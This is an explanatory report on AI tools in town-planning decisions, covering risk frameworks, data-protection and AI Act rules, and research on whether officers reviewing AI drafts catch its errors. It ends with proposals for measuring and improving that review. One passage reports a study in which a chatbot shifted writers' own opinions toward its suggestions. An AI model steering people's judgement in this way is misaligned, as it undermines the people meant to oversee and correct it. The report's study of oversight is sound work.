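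Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch. Carrying out a level's required safeguards doesn't lower the level by itself, but the second assessment can produce a different level if the information has changed. The guidance tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know which one is correct. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because an uncertain safeguard earns few or no points, but it can understate the risk when applied to risk questions. A council that had never studied how long a bad decision would affect residents could get a lower risk score than one that had.

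The weighting of points also suits decisions about benefits and visas better than decisions about land. Data can contribute up to 55 points, slightly more than impact. Software that proposes a site for 200 homes could affect thousands of people, but it may use hardly any personal information and so avoid many of the points for data.

Such software might not need an assessment, because choosing sites for a plan is closer to a policy decision than an administrative one. The directive covers administrative decisions, which affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. For AI that supports policy decisions, the scope guide only suggests voluntary compliance.

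The guide covers AI even when it only assists an officer, for example by summarising an applicant's information or recommending approval. It leaves out software that checks whether a form is complete or applies a clear legal limit, such as a minimum age. By analogy, PlanAssist would be covered, but a program that compares a shed with a statutory height limit might not be, even though no officer sees the permit. This exclusion makes sense if applying the height limit involves no judgement, unlike applying the setback rule to the shed on Mill Lane.

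### New South Wales grades the tool

In New South Wales, AI tools for planning must also comply with a state-wide risk framework. GovTech Review's *NSW announces framework to strengthen AI oversight* (2026) reports that the state government announced a redesigned version in February. An agency answers questions about its system, and the framework generates the risk level and required safeguards. According to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, an agency can't decide for itself after the assessment that no further action is needed. An AI Review Committee examines high-risk and critical-risk systems, while agencies assess low-risk ones themselves.

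The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services. The chatbot would rate as high risk because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. DAISY is fairly similar, but it would not have counted as risky under Blacktown's flat rule because it makes no decisions.

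CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped separate intrinsic risks from design risks in the framework. An intrinsic risk exists whether AI, ordinary software or a person does the task. For example, wrongly approving the demolition of a Georgian house causes a permanent loss. Using a model that might misread the drawings of that house adds a design risk, which better engineering can reduce. Keeping the two apart helps avoid the problem with Canada's deduction, where good engineering can lower the score even though the loss would be just as permanent.

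However, both frameworks grade a whole system, while an officer reviews one application at a time. The same software might handle both a plain 1980s extension and a thatched cottage. A single grade would require too much review of the extension or too little of the cottage, unless the council also sorted the applications.

### When the law requires human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about people on its own. *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), a review of court rulings by the law firm Covington, lists three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

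The most important ruling concerned Schufa, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, even though it was the lender that refused the loan.

By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation to refuse an extension could count as the decision if the officer's approval were a formality. The comparison isn't exact, because Schufa and the lender were separate organisations and the court worried that a gap between their responsibilities would leave the borrower unprotected. A council is responsible for both the recommendation and the approval. UK courts also don't have to follow the ruling, although they can consider it.

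The UK has since rewritten its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which ministers have brought into force in stages. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An organisation can make most such decisions as long as it tells the person, lets them comment and contest the result, and provides a human to intervene if they ask. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. A planning file can easily contain such data, for instance if a family wants a downstairs bathroom for a disabled grandmother. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

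The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on these decisions on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, warns against treating human review as a formality and says competent people should carry it out promptly. The Dutch regulator says reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In a planning office, a reviewer would look at a neighbour's photographs if the software had processed only the text of her letter.

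Organisations can overestimate how much human involvement their decisions have. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO found many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. This finding is about recruitment and is not evidence about councils, but a council could make the same mistake if it assumed that a signature on every file was enough human involvement.

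### Whether planning decisions are covered

A refused householder application probably meets the condition about effects, because the refusal denies a named person a legal permission. A neighbour's position is less certain. An approval doesn't change her legal rights in the same way, so she would have to show that losing daylight was similarly significant. A housebuilding company that applies has no rights under this law, which protects only people.

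Data protection law is least suited to decisions like the choice of a site for 200 homes. That choice may change the daily lives of everyone nearby, but it's usually a decision about land rather than an identified person, so a resident of the next street would struggle to use data protection law to demand that a human reconsider it. Planning law gives that resident other protection, including consultation and an independent examination of the plan.

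The UK provisions also depend partly on someone asking for a person to intervene, so they will mostly reveal wrongful refusals, as appeals do. English councils have little room to use this route for house extensions because the delegation rules already require an officer to decide them.

The EU's AI Act uses a separate test for requiring human oversight, based on whether a system is "high-risk". Article 14 requires designers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The amount of oversight should match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

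The duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the EU AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, set these dates.

That list covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and access to essential public benefits. It doesn't mention planning permission or plan-making, so software that drafts an officer's report or scores housing sites is probably not high-risk under the Act. The list does include AI that acts as a safety component in managing road traffic, which could cover some systems that control traffic lights. It also includes AI that helps a court to research facts and apply the law, and in some countries courts hear planning disputes.

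Even where these laws apply, they settle only part of the question. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight. The *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends more formal and robust oversight where automated decision-making (ADM) is likely to create a high risk, and accepts lighter checks elsewhere. Planning bodies still have to turn this recommendation into instructions for an officer with 40 applications.

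### Advice from planning institutes

Professional planning bodies mostly let their members decide how much human review is needed. The Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI), the UK's main planning institute, issued practice advice in March 2025. It describes the available tools, and members decide whether, when and how to use them.

RTPI members still have to follow its general code of conduct. Mark Hand discusses the ethical use of AI under that code in a post republished by the IHBC, the institute for historic building professionals. He also complains that AI tools are "drowning planners in clever-sounding objection letters". If so, planners will probably have less time to review each file.

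Surveyors have a firmer rule, a professional standard on AI that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors brought in on 9 March 2026. *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (Ward, 2026) explains that members and regulated firms must comply with it. A surveyor and a planner working on the same site may therefore have different professional duties when they use AI.

The American Planning Association describes AI as an assistant. In the association's *Three Ways AI Can Be a Planner's Friend* (December 2025), Dulko advises planners to learn how language models work because the models can generate misinformation. She recommends using them to draft reports and summarise hundreds of pages of policy, and argues that the tools are only as effective as the judgement guiding them. This advice is sound but incomplete, because planners who request a summary of a 300-page document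 must still decide how much of the original to read.

In an earlier paper for the association, in *AI in Planning*, Andrews, Cooke and colleagues emphasize the user's competence more. They warn that AI could worsen inequality if planners are unprepared and don't question the systems they use.

The Planning Institute of Australia's guidance note of February 2025 comes closer to a usable test. *Can artificial intelligence improve planning*, an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, explains that the institute distinguishes rule-based AI, whose results a reviewer can trace, from machine learning, whose results can be hard to explain. The article adds that people, often officials accountable to voters, should make planning decisions that require judgement.

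The Municipal Association of Victoria's *AI Planning Report* (2025), which drew on more than 250 planning, technology and procurement professionals from 70% of the Australian state's councils, also recommends automating administrative work and leaving professional judgement to planners. New South Wales planning minister Paul Scully made the same distinction in the state planning department's *NSW takes the lead on adoption of Artificial Intelligence in planning*, saying the government wants planners to do complex assessments instead of "checking for typos or formatting errors".

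### Five criteria and three decisions

Several considerations recur in these frameworks and guidelines, although no single document combines them for planning:

- **Reversibility**: how hard it would be to undo a mistake. This largely separates Canada's four levels.
- **Discretion**: how much the result depends on judgement instead of a fixed rule.
- **People affected**: how many people would bear the consequences, and how seriously.
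- **Contested values**: whether reasonable people disagree about what matters most.
- **Ease of checking**: whether a reviewer can compare the output with something reliable in a reasonable time.

A council might use AI in each of these three decisions. A family wants planning permission for a loft conversion with a large dormer window. The owner of a listed building, which is legally protected for its special architectural or historic interest, wants to remove an eighteenth-century staircase to install a lift. The council has to choose a site for 200 homes.

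The table rates the suggested level of review for each decision from 1 (light) to 5 (intensive). The ratings are illustrative, and another planner might move several of them by a point.

| Criterion | Loft conversion | Listed staircase | Site for 200 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | 2: the owner could alter or remove the dormer | 5: nobody can bring back the original staircase | 3: the council can drop the site, but not easily once building starts |
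| Discretion | 3: some judgement about design and privacy | 3: clear policy, with judgement about the reasons for removal | 5: many defensible answers |
| People affected | 2: the family and a few neighbours | 1: mainly the owner's household | 5: thousands of present and future residents |
| Contested values | 3: more space against the neighbours' privacy | 2: heritage against easier access | 5: housing, countryside, traffic and fairness |
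| Ease of checking | 2: compare the drawings with the site | 2: a specialist can inspect the staircase | 4: requires checking the rejected sites as well |
| **Average** | **2.4** | **2.6** | **4.4** |

Averaging gives the staircase almost the same score as the loft, which is wrong because a mistake about the staircase would be permanent. The low ratings for the other criteria have offset the rating for reversibility, which matters most. Canada's points total can have the same problem, because reversibility is only one of the matters covered by 20 impact questions.

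A better method is to let the highest rating set the minimum level of review. The loft would then need level 3, while the staircase and the housing site would both need level 5. Almost all building work is hard to undo, so nearly every application would need level 5 unless the council reserved a rating of 5 for losses that no reasonable amount of money could repair.

The highest rating also indicates what kind of review would help.

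The main difficulties with the loft conversion are design and privacy. Before accepting the AI's recommendation, the officer could open the drawings, check what the dormer would overlook and read the adjoining neighbours' letters. For one in 20 of these applications, a colleague could make the decision again from the original file to test whether the usual checks are enough.

When an AI draft concerns a listed staircase, the council should send a conservation specialist to record the staircase's age and condition before reading the draft. Spending longer on the draft would be a poor use of time if nobody had seen the staircase. If the specialist and the software disagreed, keeping only part of the staircase wouldn't be a workable compromise, so the specialist would need to go back to the physical evidence. A second specialist could review any decision to remove original material.

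The choice of housing site involves a disagreement about values, which more checking by one officer would not resolve. Councillors should approve the criteria and weights before they see a ranking, and officers should examine some of the sites the software rejected. Residents and the independent inspector then need enough information to challenge the choice. Highland's statement that an officer always decides would be an incomplete safeguard here, because elected councillors have to take responsibility for the plan.

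These levels depend on sorting the cases correctly. If a digital map omits a conservation area, the software may send a loft conversion there for the same quick check as any other. The officer should be able to move a case to a higher level without asking a manager, and the council should include apparently simple cases in its random sample. Moving a case down should require a second person's agreement, because an officer with a long queue has an incentive to judge a case simple.

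## How well human review catches errors

Every arrangement short of full automation, including sorting applications into light and intensive review, relies on reviewers noticing when the software is wrong. No published experiments seem to count how many errors planning officers catch in AI drafts, so most of the evidence comes from other people who decide with a machine's help, such as doctors, judges and child-welfare staff.

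Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, describes in its summary of research on automation. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an officer accepts a daylight result that depends on a misplaced window. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine never flagged it, as when a conservation area is missing from the digital map.

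### Studies of public officials

Governments often write human review into their rules on algorithms without checking that it works. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for it, mostly laws and official guidance. (He is not the Green who helped to develop PlanAI.) Twenty of the policies restrict "solely" automated decisions. Another 14, including Canada's directive, stress that people keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful" precisely.

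Green then compared these policies with earlier research on how people use automated advice, and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and so detained more people. Green argues that oversight rules can therefore give false reassurance, and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for a bad algorithm to front-line staff.

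His paper surveys policies and reviews existing research without reporting a new experiment, and it predates the language models that now draft planning reports. Much of its evidence also concerns predictions that can later be checked, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. No comparable check can show whether a larger home was worth a neighbour's lost daylight.

Green mentions one study with a better result. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The staff overrode many of their software's errors and were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, possibly because they had other information about each family. Ben, the officer who reads a draft without opening any other document, has nothing comparable to check it against.

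In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human adviser. Participants in the Netherlands received a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm and the expert about equally in both experiments, the first with 605 people and the second with 904.

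The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of which adviser made the prediction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective adherence either. The researchers suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits had made officials more alert to discrimination.

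These results are evidence against the idea that officials trust computers more than human experts. They don't show that officials reject bad advice, because officials might follow it just as readily from either source.

Selective adherence would also be easy to miss in a planning office. If officers overrode 10% of recommendations to refuse overall, but only 4% when the applicant's surname suggested a minority background, the overall rate would still look healthy. A council could check for this by comparing override rates between groups, or by giving officers test files that differ only in the applicant's name.

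Interviews with officials gave similar results to the Dutch experiments. The Living Library's *From satisficing to artificing* summarises research by Thea Snow, who found that front-line staff most often combined an algorithm's advice with their own judgement. Some ignored the advice, and few simply deferred to it. But interviews record what people think they do, and people who rely too heavily on a tool may not realise it.

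The type of participant seems to matter a good deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine recruited online crowdworkers to judge things in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work, and all four studies that found no bias tested experts on such tasks.

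Planning officers are experts doing their own jobs, which may help them catch errors. But an officer with 40 more files to get through has a reason to rush, as does a crowdworker paid by the task. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier findings that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it.

### Whether people and AI do better together

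Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did it together. The paper reports each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is the number of standard deviations between two average scores, corrected for small samples.

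The same team repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that drafts planning reports. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By late October 2026, this had produced 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of them included a score for the AI working alone.

| People using AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
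|---|---|---|
| People working alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but the combination usually does worse than the stronger of the two alone. The two reviews share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. Both found that results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages don't reliably predict how any particular office will do. The 2026 figures may also contain mistakes by the agents, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

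Two tasks in the 2024 review help explain the losses. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were 55% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate, and people who saw the AI's answers were 69% accurate. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Across the studies reviewed, combinations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

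This should worry an authority whose software becomes better than its officers at a task such as measuring daylight, because the officers would then be less likely to know which measurements to reject. This is another reason to have trainees write some reports themselves.

The averages don't show how many of the AI's errors people caught. In the hotel task, the AI got 27 reviews in 100 wrong, and people using it got 31 wrong. They might have corrected ten of its mistakes and changed 14 of its right answers to wrong ones, or corrected two and made six new errors. A planning authority would want to know which, because reviewers who miss errors need better evidence, while those who make good drafts worse may need to intervene less.

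The comparison with AI alone also has limited use in planning. The experiments had to score each answer, but many planning decisions have no agreed right answer. An English council also can't let software decide applications for house extensions, however well it scores, because the law requires an officer to decide them. The council can change how officers and software divide the work. In the 2026 review, people and AI did better in experiments that gave them different parts of a task. Those comparisons were exploratory, so something else about the experiments may explain the result.

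### Experiments with language models

Doctors have taken part in some of the most careful trials of language models. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from AI, summarises three randomised trials:

- In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself.
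- In a trial that Goh and colleagues reported in 2025, doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. They did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.
- In 2026, Everett and colleagues tried giving doctors the AI's opinion first or as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

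The extra time in the 2025 trial matters for planning because ministers want AI to make officers faster. A tool may improve decisions by giving people more to think about, and this benefit could disappear if managers cut the time to think.

None of these trials mainly tested how doctors respond to bad advice. An earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023 came closer, though it did not use a language model. When clinicians received recommendations from a systematically biased AI, their diagnoses became less accurate. Showing them a visual explanation of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

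*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists with AI advice that was sometimes wrong, again not from a language model. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, which protects them from bad advice but can lead them to ignore good advice. Reliance rose with confidence, so a planning officer who feels sure of an AI-assisted decision is not necessarily judging it well.

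The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study that may be the most relevant to the planning balance. When people wrote with a chatbot's help, it shifted the opinions in the text towards its own suggestions, and the writers' own opinions as well. If officers respond in the same way, one who edits a draft recommending approval may come to believe sincerely that the larger home is worth the lost daylight. A reviewer checking for factual errors would not catch this, because the change is in the officer's judgement.

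### What an unchanged report can show

OKDiario points out that PlanAssist's figure, more than 70% of reports approved unchanged, only reflects what officers accepted. The same is true of the redaction tool's figure, 92% of suggestions accepted by users. Malmqvist and Barber measured that tool's accuracy separately, and it scored 0.84 for reading document titles and 0.88 for dates, where 1 is perfect. These scores aren't directly comparable with the acceptance rate.

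Three quantities determine how many reports go through unchanged:

- e is the share of drafts that contain an error.
- d is the share of those errors that officers detect and correct.
- s is the share of sound drafts that officers edit anyway, for instance to improve the wording.

The unchanged share is then:

unchanged = (1 − e)(1 − s) + e(1 − d)

The first term is the sound drafts that officers leave alone, and the second is the faulty drafts whose errors they miss. Here are two invented councils, each with 1,000 AI-drafted reports:

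| | Council A | Council B |
|---|---|---|
| Error share, e | 2% | 20% |
| Detection rate, d | 90% | 50% |
| Sound drafts edited anyway, s | 28.8% | 25% |
| Drafts with an error | 20 | 200 |
| Errors that officers correct | 18 | 100 |
| Sound drafts left unchanged | 698 | 600 |
| Faulty drafts left unchanged | 2 | 100 |
| **Total left unchanged** | **700** | **700** |

Both councils could say that officers approved 70% of reports unchanged, although Council B let through 50 times as many errors. With a 70% rate, the number of missed errors could be anywhere from 0 to 700.

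A rise in the share of drafts approved unchanged is not necessarily good news either. Suppose Council B's officers get tired and their detection rate falls from 50% to 20%. They then approve 160 faulty drafts instead of 100, and that share rises from 70% to 76%, which the supplier's graph would show as an improvement.

The formula also slightly overstates how well reviewers catch errors. It assumes that a draft with a missed error stays unchanged, but edited reports can contain missed errors too. For example, an officer may correct the spelling of a street name and leave the wrong daylight result in the same report.

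A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that officers are deferring to the software, because they might have reached the same decisions without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes this point with a model of judges who receive risk scores. A judge agrees with the software at least as often as she relies on it, since she sometimes agrees by coincidence. Councils grant about nine in ten householder applications, so a program that always recommended approval would match about 90% of officers' decisions on them even if it influenced none.

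The paper also models a judge who relies more on the software as it advises on more of her cases. This is a plausible assumption, not a finding. If it holds for planning officers, a trial that gives them an AI draft for one application in ten will underestimate how much they rely on drafts once every application has one.

### Ways to measure review

A council that wants to count errors instead of edits has several ways to do it.

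In a seeded-error test, the council plants known mistakes in some drafts and counts how many the officers catch. It might take 40 old applications, move a window by a metre in some drafts, and delete a flooding objection from the summary in others. This gives a direct estimate of d. If officers catch 30 of the 40, their detection rate is 75%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%. The council should report visible mistakes and omissions separately, since officers will probably catch far fewer omissions.

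The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of the errors that remain in live files. If officers corrected 60 real errors over the same period and they catch 75% of errors, there were probably about 80, and they missed about 20. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Officers who know they are being tested may also look harder than usual. Mixing the planted drafts with live work would make the test more realistic, but the council would have to make sure that no planted error reaches a decision notice.

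In a **blind parallel assessment**, a second officer assesses the same application without seeing the AI draft. If the two officers disagree about a measurement, someone can go and check it, but both may have a defensible view of the planning balance. The council therefore needs to know how often officers disagree when neither uses AI. Suppose that happens in 8% of cases. If an officer with an AI draft and an officer without one also disagree in 8% of cases, there is little sign of a problem, but a rate of 15% would need explaining.

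Blind assessment can also show how much the recommendation influences officers. If officers who haven't seen it agree with the software in 85% of cases, and those who have seen it agree in 97%, the recommendation has probably changed the outcome in at least 12% of cases. This comparison doesn't show whether those changes were improvements.

**Random audits.** An auditor picks finished files at random and checks them again from the original documents. The number of files needed depends on how rare the errors are. If 2% of files are wrong, the chance that a random file is sound is 0.98, and the chance that all of n files are sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself n times. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the council needs:

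1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 149. With 148 files, the chance is just under 95%.

A sample of 149 would contain about three errors on average, enough to detect a problem but too few to measure it well. If the audit finds none, the council can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of its files are wrong. Publishing this would be much more informative than publishing an approval rate.

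The calculation assumes a large number of files and an auditor who never misses an error. If the auditor catches only 80% of the errors in the files she opens, she needs to check 186 files for the same confidence. If she catches every error but the council has only 300 files, with six errors among them, she needs to check 117, because each check noticeably reduces the number of files left.

An audit would easily distinguish the two invented councils. A random sample of 149 of the 700 unchanged reports would turn up about 21 errors on average at Council B. At Council A it would probably turn up none, since the chance of finding at least one of the two errors there is only 38%. At two hours per reassessment, the audit would take 298 hours, or about eight weeks of one officer's time.

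**Appeal outcomes.** A council can count appeals at no extra cost, and an independent inspector judges them. But appeals test almost no approvals. Suppose a council refuses 100 of 1,000 applications, 20 families appeal and six win. The council learns something about 20 refusals but nothing about the 900 approvals, where a wrong daylight result is most likely to harm a neighbour. A sudden rise in the appeals a council loses after it introduces AI drafts would be a good reason for an audit, but an audit could still be needed if the rate stays steady.

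Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify its choice in writing, with evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get approval after a public review. For a council, the evidence might come from a seeded-error test on old applications, run before the software is used on live ones.

### Remedies and their cost in officer time

If an assessment takes two hours to write and an AI draft takes 20 minutes to check, as assumed earlier, the software saves 1,667 hours over 1,000 reports. The table shows how much of that time several remedies would use. The times are illustrative.

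| Remedy | Extra time per report | Extra hours for 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| The officer notes a view before seeing the draft | 15 minutes | 250 |
| The software shows evidence before its recommendation | 5 minutes | 83 |
| The officer can't approve for ten minutes | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 167 |
| A second officer reads every draft | 20 minutes | 333 |
| A second officer assesses one in ten from the file | 2 hours each | 200 |

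Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation has the best direct evidence. According to *Trusting the Tool*, it reduces over-reliance. A planning officer could, for example, record a provisional decision in the site visit notes. Deciding first may not improve decisions overall, because an officer can also be too attached to a wrong first view. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors improved whether the AI's opinion came first or second.

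A more refined version collects the person's view first, then offers advice only when it is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports an experiment in which people who received advice selectively made more accurate predictions than people who always received it. Those who always received advice paid less attention to it and often failed to recognise when it was useful. A planning version might offer advice only when the officer's measurement differed from the software's, so it would not flag a mistake that both had made.

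**Showing evidence first** means the officer sees the floor plan, with the window and the 45-degree line marked, before the word "approve". The kind of evidence seems to matter. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch, but can otherwise increase it. This may partly explain why the 2024 review found no significant effect from explanations, while the 2026 review found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. An officer can check a marked drawing in a minute, but a fluent paragraph on why the loss of light is acceptable contains nothing to measure and may only make the draft more persuasive.

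Minimum review times are easy to enforce, but officers can easily get around them. An officer who approves drafts after ten seconds could leave the file open for ten minutes while answering email. The research on time pressure supports giving officers enough time, but it doesn't show that making them wait helps. A manager could instead check the software's log and ask why one officer's median review takes 40 seconds when everyone else takes 15 minutes. The officer may have too many cases.

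**Second readers** help most when they work independently. If Council B added a second officer who also caught half of the errors, and whose misses were unrelated to the first officer's, the number of faulty reports getting through would fall from 100 to 50. If both officers read only the draft, they would tend to miss the same errors, because neither could tell from the draft that a window was in the wrong place. In the worst case, the second review would take 333 hours and all 100 faulty reports would still get through. Having the second officer reassess one application in ten from the original file takes less time and also measures how well the team is doing. It corrects few errors directly, so the council has to act on the results.

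Holding reviewers accountable takes little time. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research showing that people examine a decision more thoroughly and consider more information when they expect to answer for it. The paper suggests that direct contact with the people affected might have a similar effect. For example, a planning officer who has visited a neighbour's home and will have to explain the approval to her has a good reason to check how the development would affect her.

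A council would have time to combine some of these. Having every officer note a view first and a colleague reassess one report in ten would take 450 of the 1,667 hours saved, leaving about 1,217. If the council has already promised all the saved hours to faster decisions, it will have no time left for checking.

A planning department could also test a remedy before adopting it permanently, by planting the same errors in the drafts given to two groups of officers and asking only one group to decide before reading the draft. It would need about 93 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the detection rate from 50% to 70%. That is a lot for one department, but the 12 councils joining the PlanAssist trial could reach that number together if each planted 16 errors, split evenly between the two groups.
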